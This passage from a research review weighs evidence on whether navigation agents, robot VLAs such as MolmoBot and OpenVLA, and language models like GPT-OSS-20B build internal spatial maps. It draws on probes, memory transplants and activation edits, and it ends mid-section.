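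The controls therefore scored about 72, nine points more than the first agents, without any useful information about the house. Part of this gap arises because the experimenters dropped the 5% of trips in which the first agent failed to reach T, since a second trip makes sense only after a successful first one. This alone raises the first agents' average to about 66. The other six points or so must come from a difference in how the second agents trained or began their trips. The thirteen-point gain over the controls is still large, and since the untrained network's memory gave no benefit, the first agents must have learned to store something useful.

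The memory helped just as much when the second agent had to go from T back to S. A stored list of movements such as "forward, forward, left" would have been a poor guide in that direction.

The second agents also took shortcuts. Wijmans and colleagues searched 216 of the first agents' trips for excursions, where the agent went off and came back in a rough loop. At least one excursion occurred in 62% of the trips, and the average length was 8.2 m. The second agents left out much more of these excursions when they had the real memory (0.52 on the experimenters' measure, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 for the controls).

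The evidence that second agents went somewhere new is weaker. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the first agent's, and 0.55 m on the way back. That is about one or two forward steps, so the second agent may mostly have been cutting corners within a room. An agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path, so the excursion scores, which have controls, are better evidence.

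The transplant shows that the memory contains information a similar agent can learn to use, but not that the first agent was using it, since the first agent had already arrived. The experiment with shortened memories makes it much more likely that the first agents were using this information, because they got worse when they lost their older observations.

### A layout, or just a route?

A second agent could save a lot of distance using only a record of the first agent's route with the loops removed. Wijmans and colleagues found that the first agent's memory drops loops. They trained networks to predict an agent's past positions from its current memory. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when they used a memory from a different trip. The errors were larger for positions on excursions. The first agents' memories kept what was useful for reaching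 the goal and lost much of the rest, which partly explains the second agents' shortcuts.

The evidence for a layout comes from a decoder, a separate network that predicted a floor plan of clear areas from the agent's final memory. The plans covered only places within 2.5 m of the agent's path, in houses that neither the decoder nor the agent had trained on. Wijmans and colleagues scored each plan by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks.

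If the predicted and true regions are the same size, an IoU of 32.5% means they share about half their area, and an IoU of 12.5% means they share a little over a fifth. So the decoded plans are well above the baseline but still rough. They also depend partly on what the decoder has learned about houses. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, because corridors have two walls.

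Testing a decoder that receives only the list of visited positions would help as a further control. The path alone reveals a strip of clear floor, and a decoder trained on hundreds of houses could guess much of the layout from the shape of that strip. If the position-only decoder did much worse than 32.5%, the agent's memory would have to contain information about walls as well as the route. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't settle this, because an untrained network may lose the path as well as any information about walls.

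Wijmans and colleagues also tested second agents with their position and heading inputs set to zero. These agents had to rely on path integration and could often complete trips of up to 5 m. But their movements were perfectly predictable, and they had received an extra training reward for turning the right way.

None of this amounts to a cognitive map by O'Keefe and Nadel's strict definition, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. An animal with a cognitive map can reach its goal from any starting place without anyone telling it where it is, whereas the blind agents usually received their coordinates. The blind agents do have a spatial model by this report's looser definition, because their memory contains information about the route and probably the obstacles, and they need that information to reach the goal. The experimenters reset this memory after each trip.

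### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues also trained decoders on the memory of an agent with a depth camera, and found no convincing map, even though this agent receives everything a blind agent does and much more. The trained agent's IoU was 40.1%, lower than the 42.9% for an untrained network. The trained agent did better when accuracy was averaged across clear and blocked areas, at 61.8% compared with 53.1%, but chance on that measure is 50%. They couldn't try a transplant because agents with cameras already take nearly the shortest path, which leaves a second agent little to improve.

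They think a camera makes the problem too easy. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on the simplest strategy that earns the reward, and an agent that can see the doorway doesn't need to remember where the wall is, while a blind agent can't rely on looking. They add that an agent with a camera might keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect to which, and get the details by looking.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it, because the agent with the camera also had a different network and had trained on different houses, and either might make its memory harder to decode. A better experiment would be to train otherwise identical agents with camera ranges of 10 m, 3 m and 1 m, and one with no camera. If Wijmans and colleagues are right, the floor plan should get easier to decode from memory as the range gets shorter. Researchers could also give agents with good cameras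 a task that they can't do from the current view alone, such as returning to a room they saw ten minutes ago after the direct route has been blocked. And they could wipe such an agent's memory halfway through an ordinary trip. If this made no difference, the agent wouldn't need a map on that trip.

Other work suggests that the memories of agents with cameras contain some spatial information. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found that visual navigation agents encode which nearby locations they can reach, whether the target is in view and how far they have come from the start. Masking certain single neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour. Most of the encoded information is about the agent's immediate situation, and an agent could have it without a map of the house.

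Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a fast-moving physical robot over 262 trips in a real building. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, they report that the robot's memory contained elements of the scene's structure and somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon. This is a reason not to treat the failed decoding as proof that agents with cameras remember nothing about their surroundings, though it doesn't show that they remember a floor plan.

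### Mazes without a position sensor

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, gave agents limited sight. The agents moved through mazes of 10 × 10 squares, about 30% of them blocked, and saw only the 3 × 3 patch around them. Unlike Wijmans and colleagues' agents, they never received their coordinates. Whenever an agent reached the goal, the experimenters returned it to the start with its memory intact, so it could do better on the next attempt. The agents reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes, and on their last attempts they took routes close to the shortest path.

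To find out what the memory contained, Jin and Jia turned each path into a small image with a bright ridge along the route. They then looked for weighted sums of the network's activations that correlated with weighted sums of the image's pixels. The ten strongest correlations were all above 0.8. The baseline is less clear, because Jin and Jia write that correlations for random networks stayed near 0.1–0.2, but one of their figures shows a partly randomised network with strong correlations in the first few pairs.

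Jin and Jia learned more by changing the agent's memory. An agent in a new maze normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they replaced its memory with the activations associated with the best route through that maze, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they randomised everything in the new memory except the parts that correlated with the path images, but about 250 when they randomised only those parts.

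Jin and Jia describe the last result as a collapse in performance, and they claim in their introduction that disturbing these activations doubles path length and halves success. But the step counts show only that the agent lost the benefit of the transplant and went back to normal. The experiment is good evidence that these activations can guide an agent along a route, but it doesn't show that an ordinary agent fails without them.

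This transplant improves on the one in the simulated houses because the receiving network needed no extra training to use the memory. Its weakness is that Jin and Jia matched activations to the shapes of paths, not to the positions of walls. They also cut agents off from the maze and repeatedly fed them the views from a good route. From random starting states, the runs that produced the right movements settled into the same cycle of activations, as one would expect if the agent had stored a routine for getting through the maze. To show that it has a map, someone could transplant the memory, block a square on the route and see whether the agent takes the best way round without exploring first.

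*From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers that use a record of recent experience to find their way in a new environment. It reports that their internal codes for places in a grid world came to match the grid's geometry, although nothing in training required this. This match is a correlation, which is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

Interventions have given clearer results in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. The network had no built-in predictor or search procedure.

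The study can show whether the agent works out future movements before making them. It can't show that an agent remembers places out of sight, because this agent sees the whole board at every step. The agent's memory has the same 8 × 8 arrangement as the board, with a set of activations for each square, because its designers made it that way.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict these moves. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes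 replaced one that was blocked. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans on boards designed with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's code for "never" to the squares on the short route and the code for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. When they made this edit in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. A similar edit made it push a box the long way round 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The agent evidently uses these codes to choose its moves.

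An agent could have a plan like this without representing what each move does. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for that representation in the weights of a similar network. They found activations that represent movement in a given direction from each square, and weights that extend a path from one square to the next in that direction. The weights therefore encode how each move changes position, which is part of what this report calls a predictor. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations that stop a path and can erase its last few steps.

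When the researchers stopped 59 groups of path activations from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 non-path groups reduced it by 10.5%. The number of groups disrupted doesn't fully explain this difference, because disrupting 37 randomly chosen path groups reduced the share by 41.3%. The researchers also strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 one. This suggests that they had correctly understood what the weights do.

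Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that capable agents must contain a predictor, but not where it is. Researchers have found part of such a predictor in the Sokoban network. Because that network's memory was designed to match the board, the finding doesn't show that an LSTM navigating a house would contain anything similar.

### Grid-like units

Some researchers have looked for activity like that of the brain's grid cells, a more specific sign of a map. A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever a rat is at any corner of an imaginary grid of triangles covering the floor. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes a hand-designed neural network that estimates position from speed and heading and produces this firing pattern.

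"Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents" (Banino et al., 2018) describes a network that learned path integration. The network received the speed and turns of a simulated rat and had to predict the activity of simulated cells that signal place and heading. Some of its units developed grid-like patterns of activity. The researchers then connected the network to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which could find goals and use shortcuts when doors opened.

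The finding by Banino and colleagues is less relevant to whether navigation produces maps than it may seem, because they trained the first network to report position. We would expect that network to represent position, though the grid-like form of the representation is surprising. Wijmans and colleagues trained their agents only to reach goals, and they leave open whether those agents have grid-like units.

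Schaeffer and colleagues (2022), in "No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience", object that even the form depends on the designers' choices. They trained thousands of networks to do path integration under different settings. Most learned to do it well, but few developed grid-like units. Those units appeared only under particular settings, especially for how position affects the simulated place cells whose activity the networks had to predict. If so, the grid-like units reflect these choices more than what navigation requires.

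Later work gives some support to both sides. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review, describes several kinds of network that develop grid-like units when they learn path integration. It adds that requiring an efficient code for position can produce the hexagonal pattern by itself, and that path integration then aligns the axes of the different units. On this account, the grids are more than an accident of one design. But one of the networks it describes had to predict place cells whose response was a bump surrounded by a dip, which is the kind of design choice Schaeffer and colleagues meant.

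Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units in networks that navigate by vision, given suitable training settings, and also in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. Grid-like units are therefore poor evidence of a spatial model, since they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to track its position. The better test is to remove them and see whether the network can still track its position. Schøyen, Lepperød and colleagues (2023) tried this in a path-integrating network and found that units with striped patterns were crucial, while the grid-like ones were not.

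### The case for doing without a map

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal maps in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He built robots from layers of simple behaviours. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer used a central model of the surroundings. Brooks recommended using the world as its own model, because a stored model goes out of date when someone moves a chair, while a robot with good sensors can look again.

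The depth-camera agents may be relying on what they currently sense instead of a detailed internal map, as Brooks proposed. If Wijmans and colleagues' explanation is right, they learned to do this through reinforcement learning because their sensors were good enough.

But a robot can use the world as its model only for the part its sensors can reach. The blind agents couldn't see their surroundings, and without memory they almost never reached the goal. A robot with a camera has the same problem with anything behind a wall. Brooks's own laboratory soon built a robot that remembered places, Maja Matarić's Toto, which recorded landmarks as it followed walls and then used the record to return to them. Its map was spread over many simple behaviours, with no central module to consult it. The blind agents' memory, which loses most detours, is also very different from the complete central model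 that Brooks argued against.

Biologists have had a similar argument about insects. Desert ants wander in search of food and then go home in nearly a straight line. Path integration explains this without a map, because it gives the ant the direction and distance of the nest. A new shortcut between two places other than the nest would be harder to explain without a map.

In "No need for a cognitive map", Cruse and Wehner (2011) simulated an insect with a path-integration system and a set of separate memories, each linked to a landmark. The system never combined these memories into a layout of the whole area, but the simulated insect could still do several things that biologists had taken as signs of a map, including some behaviour seen in honeybees. The simulation shows only that separate memories could produce this behaviour, not that insects work this way.

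In 2014, Cheeseman and colleagues tested whether real bees navigate with a map. They used anaesthesia to shift the bees' internal clocks, which disrupted their ability to take directions from the sun, and released them somewhere unexpected. The bees first flew the wrong way but then got home about as well as bees whose clocks had not been shifted, which the researchers took as proof of a map. Cheung and colleagues (2014) replied in "Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees" that familiar views of the landscape could have guided the bees home. Cheeseman and colleagues answered that a map was still the best explanation.

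The blind agents' memory might likewise be a single layout or a collection of separate facts, such as "at this position, there is a wall on the left". Either would count as a spatial model here, because the agent would be using information about obstacles. But a collection of facts tied to one route would be much less useful on a different trip. Wijmans and colleagues tested second agents only on trips between the first agent's start and goal. A harder test would send the second agent between two places that the first had passed at different times, where the shortest route went through a door that neither agent had used.

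## What spatial information guides the movements of language-instructed robots?

The blind agents had to remember walls they could no longer sense. A robot arm reaching for a mug usually has the mug in view, so it may not need to remember where anything is. But it still has to use camera images to work out the mug's distance and direction. VLAs learn to do this by imitating recorded demonstrations, but this training doesn't specify whether or how the network represents the mug's position.

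### How a VLA turns images into movements

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* studies one VLA, MolmoBot, in detail. MolmoBot consists of two 36-layer networks, one of which is a VLM. The VLM receives an instruction such as "Pick up the mug" and images from two cameras, one with a fixed view of the workspace and one mounted on the arm next to the gripper. Each camera provides its current image and one from eight steps earlier. The VLM doesn't receive the arm's joint angles, so anything it encodes about the arm's position has to come from the images.

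The other network, called the action expert, receives the joint angles and a set of random numbers. It uses a procedure called flow matching to refine the random numbers, over ten rounds, into a short series of arm and gripper movements. The robot carries out eight of these movements, and then both networks run again. Each layer of the action expert receives the activations of the VLM layer at the same depth, but the VLM receives nothing from the action expert.

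The action expert never receives the images, so it can get the mug's position only from the VLM. Whenever the arm successfully grasps a mug it has not been shown before, information in the VLM's activations about the mug's position must have affected the movement. Information passes from the VLM to the action expert but not back. If someone trained MolmoBot's VLM to describe the arm, its descriptions could therefore draw on the images but not on the joint angles that the action expert uses.

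### Positions, distances and contact

To find out how the VLM encodes position, the researchers moved the arm and the target object independently in 945 simulated scenes. They trained linear probes on the VLM's activations and tested them in houses not used in training. The probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 and the target's with an R² of 0.75, and the typical error along each axis was smaller than the gripper's width. Each position occupied three dimensions of the activation space, as one would expect for a point in a room. When the gripper moved in a straight line, the activations in those dimensions also moved in a nearly straight line.

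The figure for the target is somewhat inflated. Tables differ in height from scene to scene, so part of a probe's score comes from identifying the scene. Once the researchers subtracted each scene's average, R² stayed at 0.92 for the gripper but fell to 0.57 for the target. The 0.57 figure is the better measure of how well the VLM tracks an object around a table.

The gripper's position is readable from the VLM's first layer. The target's position appears between layers 12 and 21, mainly in the activations for the instruction's words. It reaches the action expert from layer 18. This order makes sense because the network has to match a word such as "mug" to something in the image before it can locate the target.

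The researchers found no map of the table in the VLM's activations. They could use the activations to predict which part of the table the target occupied, but no more accurately than they could from the target's three coordinates. They could also detect other objects in the activations for the image patches where those objects appeared. But a probe trained to read the table position of every visible object failed to track the target when it moved, while a probe trained on the target alone could track it from the fixed camera. The VLM seems to work out a position only for the object it has been told to fetch, and to represent the others by where they appear in the image.

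Distance to the target has two separate codes, one for under 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. The researchers deleted 32 directions encoding far distances and then trained new probes, a precaution justified by Jiang's experiments. R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while R² for near distances stayed at 0.71. Deleting the near directions had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that one direction, with its limited precision, could not easily represent distance for both the approach, where a few centimetres hardly matter, and the grasp, where they do. The direction to the target needed only one code, which a probe could read with a median error of 11.7°, compared with 33.1° for always guessing the average direction.

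The contact probe was right 91.3% of the time on ordinary runs, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common answer, and it still worked when the experimenters forced contact at times when it would not normally occur. However, contact can already be decoded from the wrist camera's image patches at the first layer, so much of this information may simply be visible in the picture.

### Editing the wrist angle

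None of these results shows which codes the robot uses. For the wrist, the researchers changed the code and measured what the robot did.

The wrist-roll joint can turn from −172.8° to +172.8°, and the action expert receives its angle as a plain number. The hand's poses at the two ends of this range differ by only about 14°, but the action expert's activations are far apart. The researchers also forced the simulated joint through a full turn, past its physical limit, so that the final camera images matched those at the start. The VLM's activations returned exactly to where they had begun, but the action expert's did not. The VLM therefore encodes how the wrist looks, while the action expert encodes the joint reading.

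As the wrist turns, the action expert's activations trace a curve, so adding the same vector every time would not consistently mean "ten degrees further round". The researchers instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations into a few numbers and then reconstructs them, with the wrist angle laid out as a point on a circle. If E is the compression, D the reconstruction and R a rotation of that point by the angle θ, the edited activations are

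h′ = h + D(R·E(h)) − D(E(h)).

This edit changes the coded angle by θ and should leave most other things unchanged. The researchers built it only from how activations vary with the wrist's angle, without specifying what movement it should produce.

As with the corridor robot, the direction of the response shows whether the edit changed an estimate or a command. Suppose the wrist is at its target angle of 10° and the edit adds 30°. If the activations encode a command, the wrist should turn forwards, towards 40°. If they encode an estimate of the wrist's current angle, the wrist should turn backwards.

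After a single edit, the wrist turned the opposite way in the network's next movements, by about 0.33° for each degree of the edit. The researchers tested edits of 20° and 40° in both directions, in seven scenes that they had not used to train the autoencoder. They left out an eighth scene, where the wrist was already rotating strongly. Edits in opposite directions produced opposite turns, which general damage to the network would not explain. When the researchers held the edit in place for 32 steps, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle.

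This is a belief edit in the sense used here, and the held effect is roughly the size it should be. The coded angle stays 30° ahead of the real one as the wrist turns back, so it reaches the goal of 10° only when the real angle is −20°. By then the wrist has turned by 30°, which is the size of the edit.

However, the held experiment was too short to show the wrist settling there. The network makes a new plan every eight steps, so 32 steps allow four corrections. If each correction closed a third of the remaining gap, the wrist would have turned by 0.8 times the edit. If each edit pushed the wrist back by a third of the edited angle, however far it had already gone, the total would be 1.3 times the edit. The measured values lie between these two, mostly nearer 1.3. Holding the edit for 100 steps would separate the two explanations, because the wrist should come to rest only if the edit acts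 as an estimate rather than a constant push.

The angle is also an easy case because the action expert receives it directly. The experiment shows that later layers treat a sensor reading passed on to them as the wrist's current state. The positions and distances that the VLM works out from images are more interesting, but the researchers only decoded those. The same approach would work for them. If someone shifted the coded distance so that the mug seemed 5 cm nearer than it was, a robot that used the code should stop or close its gripper about 5 cm short.

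### Editing the gripper command

The gripper behaved differently. Here the researchers used the network's gradients to search for changes to the action expert's activations that would flip the gripper command between open and closed while the arm stayed still. About 70% of the variation among the resulting edits lay along a single direction. Moving the activations along that direction flipped the command without any compensation, though it also disturbed the arm somewhat.

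The contrast with the wrist is less clear than it looks, because the researchers selected the gripper edits for producing the command but built the wrist edits without reference to movement. An edit optimised to close the gripper will close it whatever the activations normally encode. Better evidence comes from layer 32, near the end of the network, where the edits that closed the gripper pointed from the activations found with an open gripper towards those found with a closed one. The natural difference between the two states in that layer therefore seems to carry the command. In layer 9, the edits did not point that way.

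A probe could still predict the gripper command well from the later layers of the VLM, but by layer 28, editing the activations flipped the command no more often than a control edit did. Someone with only the probe results might have concluded that the robot was using those activations to control its gripper.

### Results on real-robot data

After these experiments in simulation, the researchers ran MolmoBot and two other VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots. Probes recovered the gripper's position in all three models (R² from 0.78 to 0.92), and the wrist's orientation less well (0.52 to 0.69). The separate near and far codes for distance reappeared, and were sharper in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 than in MolmoBot. Since the recordings don't include objects' true positions, the researchers measured distance to the place where the gripper later began to close.

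The result for gripper position is weaker evidence than the matching one in simulation. A gripper's position can be calculated from the arm's joint angles, and on the real data the researchers probed MolmoBot's action expert, which receives those angles. π0.5 also receives joint readings, along with an image and a prompt (*Progress Probes P²*, 2026). A good score may therefore mean that the network computed the position from joint angles rather than from images. The distance result is harder to explain this way, because joint angles alone don't reveal where the object is.

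The researchers repeated the gripper edits on these recordings, and a single direction flipped the command in 94–96% of attempts in both π0.5 and MolmoAct2. They did not repeat the wrist edits, so it is unknown whether these two models would also correct for a false wrist angle. The DROID tests only ran the networks on recordings, so no robot moved.

### No record of what came before

MolmoBot receives no record of its past actions and at most two images from each camera, but it still encodes which stage of a pick-and-place task it is in. A probe on its action expert distinguished reaching, grasping, transporting and placing with 92% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

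The researchers tested how MolmoBot does this by replacing the older image with a copy of the current one, which made the arm seem to have stopped. During reaching, this shifted the probe's output towards grasping and raised the share of steps with a command to close the gripper by 43 percentage points, although the arm had not reached the object. During placing, the same change reduced that share by 68 percentage points, so the robot would have let go early. In human-made or scripted demonstrations, the arm tends to stop when the gripper opens or closes, and the researchers think MolmoBot has learned to treat a motionless arm as a sign that the next stage has begun.

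So MolmoBot infers the stage of its task from present motion, and a pause is enough to make that inference wrong. Its spatial information is limited in the same way. If someone put a box in front of the mug, the mug would soon be absent from both images, and the network would have no way to recover the mug's position. MolmoBot's spatial model is a momentary estimate that it rebuilds every time it plans. A VLA with a longer visual history might retain more.

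### Does OpenVLA predict what its movements will do?

An estimate of the present state can still support prediction. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) claim in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* that OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA trained only to imitate, has learned how its surroundings change. They tested it on 400 episodes of simulated tabletop tasks.

OpenVLA first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. Molinari and colleagues averaged this over the whole image to get e at time t, and calculated how much it would change over the next K steps:

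Δe = e(t + K) − e(t).

They then trained probes to predict Δe from activations in OpenVLA's later layers at time t. Depending on the set of tasks, the R² on test data was between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step ahead and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. Longer horizons are easier to predict because little changes in a single step, so noise makes up much of the difference between two successive embeddings.

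Probes with access to the activations scored higher than probes that received only the current embedding on every set of tasks and at every horizon, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap. If the embedding-only probes had done as well, the predictions would have come from the probes themselves rather than the model. In an early version of OpenVLA with less training, the embedding-only probes sometimes scored higher.

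This comparison is biased towards the activations, because Molinari and colleagues took the best result from four layers and two kinds of probe, and gave some probes both the activations and the embedding as input. One of these joint probes did best in 12 of the 16 combinations of task set and horizon. A probe with more inputs, picked as the best of several, will often score higher, but the advantage is consistent enough that the activations probably add some information.

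The information that OpenVLA's activations add to the image embedding may not be a prediction. The activations have access to the instruction and help determine the next movement, and the image embedding contains neither. If a probe can decode "pick up the bowl" and "the arm is about to go left" from the activations, the probe itself can learn what the image usually looks like 30 steps later. A fairer baseline would give the probe the embedding, the instruction and OpenVLA's next movement. The very small p-values that Molinari and colleagues report don't settle whether the activations contain a prediction, because they come from comparisons with shuffled data, which any real association would beat.

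A predictor also has to cover movements the robot doesn't make. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this requirement as

ψ(Fᵤ(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩.

Here x is the current state, u is a candidate series of movements, and Fᵤ(x) is the state that u would bring about. ψ is a quantity such as the height of a cup, λ(x) is the network's activations, and γ(u) is a set of probe weights that depends on the movements. The angle brackets stand for a weighted sum. Molinari and colleagues used one fixed set of weights and only the movements that occurred. They therefore tested whether the activations indicate what will happen next, but not whether the activations indicate what *would* happen if the arm went right instead of left.

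Jeong and colleagues prove that activations with this property can exist for a broad class of physical systems, and report that linear probes of this kind compared well with more flexible ones on a version of OpenVLA. But a successful probe doesn't show whether OpenVLA or the probe makes the prediction. If the activations contain the cup's present height and the probe receives the planned movement, the probe can make the prediction by adding the two. Showing that OpenVLA itself uses a prediction would require changing the predicted outcome inside the network and finding that it produces a different movement. Molinari and colleagues couldn't do this because they had averaged away the differences between parts of the image, so their results are consistent with a predictor inside OpenVLA but don't establish that there is one.

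### Progress along a route

A robot that follows directions through a building needs more information about its past, since it can't carry out "turn left after the second door" from the current view alone. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) examines four models that follow directions in simulated buildings: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. Each receives a written route and a sample of the images it has seen so far, and chooses whether to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

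Makowski and colleagues blurred a growing share of the agents' remembered images, starting with the oldest, and measured how far each model's next few moves departed from the ones it would otherwise have made. For CorrectNav and DualVLN, blurring changed the moves more as the trip went on. The effect was weaker in AwareVLN and NaVILA, which seem to depend more on recent images. These results support a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that the agents encode navigation progress, because no one trained a probe to read how much of the route a model had completed.

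They also let the models complete whole trips with blurred memories. The table shows the percentage of trips that succeeded.

| Model | No images blurred | Oldest 50% blurred | Oldest 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |

All four models clearly use their remembered images, but removing the older half lowers their performance only slightly. AwareVLN had one of the largest drops in performance, even though it also writes out reasoning about its progress, which might be expected to make up for some of the lost images.

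Altering the instruction provides better evidence of progress tracking. Makowski and colleagues replaced words with their antonyms, working from the start of the instruction to the end. In CorrectNav and DualVLN, decisions late in a trip stayed stable until the replacements reached the later part of the text, so these models rely on different parts of the instruction at different stages. They may keep track of how far they have got, or they may see a staircase and match it to the word "stairs". NaVILA's later decisions were mostly unaffected by the text, and AwareVLN's were unstable near the end even when few words had changed.

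To test this directly, researchers would locate the model's internal representation of the fraction of the route completed and increase its value halfway through a trip. If the model uses this representation to guide its movements, it should stop early or skip to a later instruction.

Makowski and colleagues also edited activations in DualVLN, and the results resemble those for the gripper more than those for the wrist. When they strengthened activations associated with the word "left" and weakened those associated with "right", left turns became 7.8% more common and right turns 3.0% less common. When they strengthened "forward" and weakened "turn", forward moves became 3.2% more common and left turns 19.3% less common, while right turns hardly changed. These shifts show that the activations influence a movement command, but they aren't evidence that the model estimates position. The tests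 covered only five episodes. They also steered AwareVLN, including on a physical robot, but that edit made the model write out its reasoning more often and did not target a spatial quantity.

### Steering without readable geometry

In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) built a robot that goes to a visible object named in an instruction. They found almost no geometry in the activations that steer it.

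They first trained a teacher network by reinforcement learning. It received exact measurements, including the goal's position relative to the robot and the distances to obstacles, and turned them into speeds for the left and right wheels. They then froze the teacher and trained an adapter that takes a camera image and an instruction and produces 256 numbers. These numbers replace the activations of one of the teacher's middle layers, and the remaining layers convert them into wheel speeds.

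The resulting robot reached its target on 90.4% of trips in the simulated room where it had trained and 80.5% in a new one. A physical version succeeded in 70.7% of 82 trials in an arena, without any training in the real world.

Linear probes recovered the goal's position and distance from the teacher's activations with an R² of 1.000, and the distance to the nearest obstacle with an R² of 0.989. This is unsurprising, since the teacher received those measurements as inputs. Probes on the adapter's 256 numbers had R² values near zero for the same measurements. Yet when Subedi and colleagues fed each set of numbers through the teacher's final layers, the two sets produced the same steering direction in 84.3% of cases.

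The agreement is looser than that percentage suggests. The left and right wheel speeds correlated with the teacher's at only 0.56 and 0.60, and a robot that steered at random would agree with the teacher about half the time if left and right turns were equally common. Training also rewarded the adapter directly for matching the teacher's wheel speeds. This favored preserving whatever determines the steering much more than preserving the distance to the goal in a form that a linear probe can read.

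The geometry may still be encoded in a nonlinear form, which a more flexible probe could look for, with a control for what the probe learns by itself. But the task requires little geometry. The target is always in view at the start, and in the teacher's training a trip was successful once the robot was within 1.5 m of the target and roughly facing it. A robot could do much of this by turning towards the target and driving forward, which O'Keefe and Nadel called following a cue. Such a robot has at most a very limited spatial model, such as "the chair is to the left". If its owner asked how many metres away the chair was, a correct answer would probably have to come from the camera image through a process other than the one guiding its movements.

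## Do language and vision-language models track where things are?

Many embodied agents use a general language model or VLM to make decisions. Unlike the blind agents, these models can reread their input. If the input includes the sentence "You are in the hall", the model doesn't need to remember where the agent is. Finding the agent's position in the model's activations may therefore show only that the model has encoded the text.

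### Decoding a map from a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, while it steered an agent through grid worlds. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floor to mazes. At every step the model received the entire grid as text, with one symbol per square for a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. It then reasoned briefly in writing and chose to move up, down, left or right.

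The researchers recorded activations in three layers, just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. The activations came from the formatting markers at those points, not from the text of the grid, so any information they held about the grid must have come from elsewhere in the text. The researchers gave a probe the activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to name what was there. Repeating this for every square produced a complete map.

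On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe labelled 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly. But their linear probe could hardly have done well, whatever the activations contained. For each kind of square c, it computes a score

s = w·h + a·x + b·y + k,

where h is the activations, x and y are the coordinates, and the weights w, a, b and k depend only on c. It then picks the kind with the highest score. Within one grid h doesn't change, so the border between any two kinds of square is a straight line and each kind has to fill a single unbroken patch. No such probe can draw scattered walls. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square. When the researchers decoded a single number instead, the distance to the goal, the linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear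 one (R² of 0.42 and 0.40 before reasoning).

The 75.7% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The example grids in the prompt have a wall around the edge. If the test grids did too, a probe could label 40 of the 121 squares in an 11 × 11 grid using only the grid's size and each square's coordinates.

The nonlinear probe rarely missed the agent or the goal, but it also gave their labels to neighbouring squares. Some of these errors probably come from the training. Each grid has only one agent, and the researchers repeated examples of the rarer kinds of square until all kinds were equally common, which encourages a probe to label too many squares "agent". The training can't explain all of the errors, because the probe's single best guess also became less accurate as the grids grew. On average, that guess was still less than two steps from the right square, even on the largest grids.

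The results were worst for walls. A likely reason is that walls take much more information to store. The agent's position on a 15 × 15 grid needs less than eight bits, while an irregular layout of walls can need close to one bit per square. The model also gains little from copying the walls into its later activations, since it can retrieve them from the text of the grid when needed.

### Do the moves fit the decoded map?

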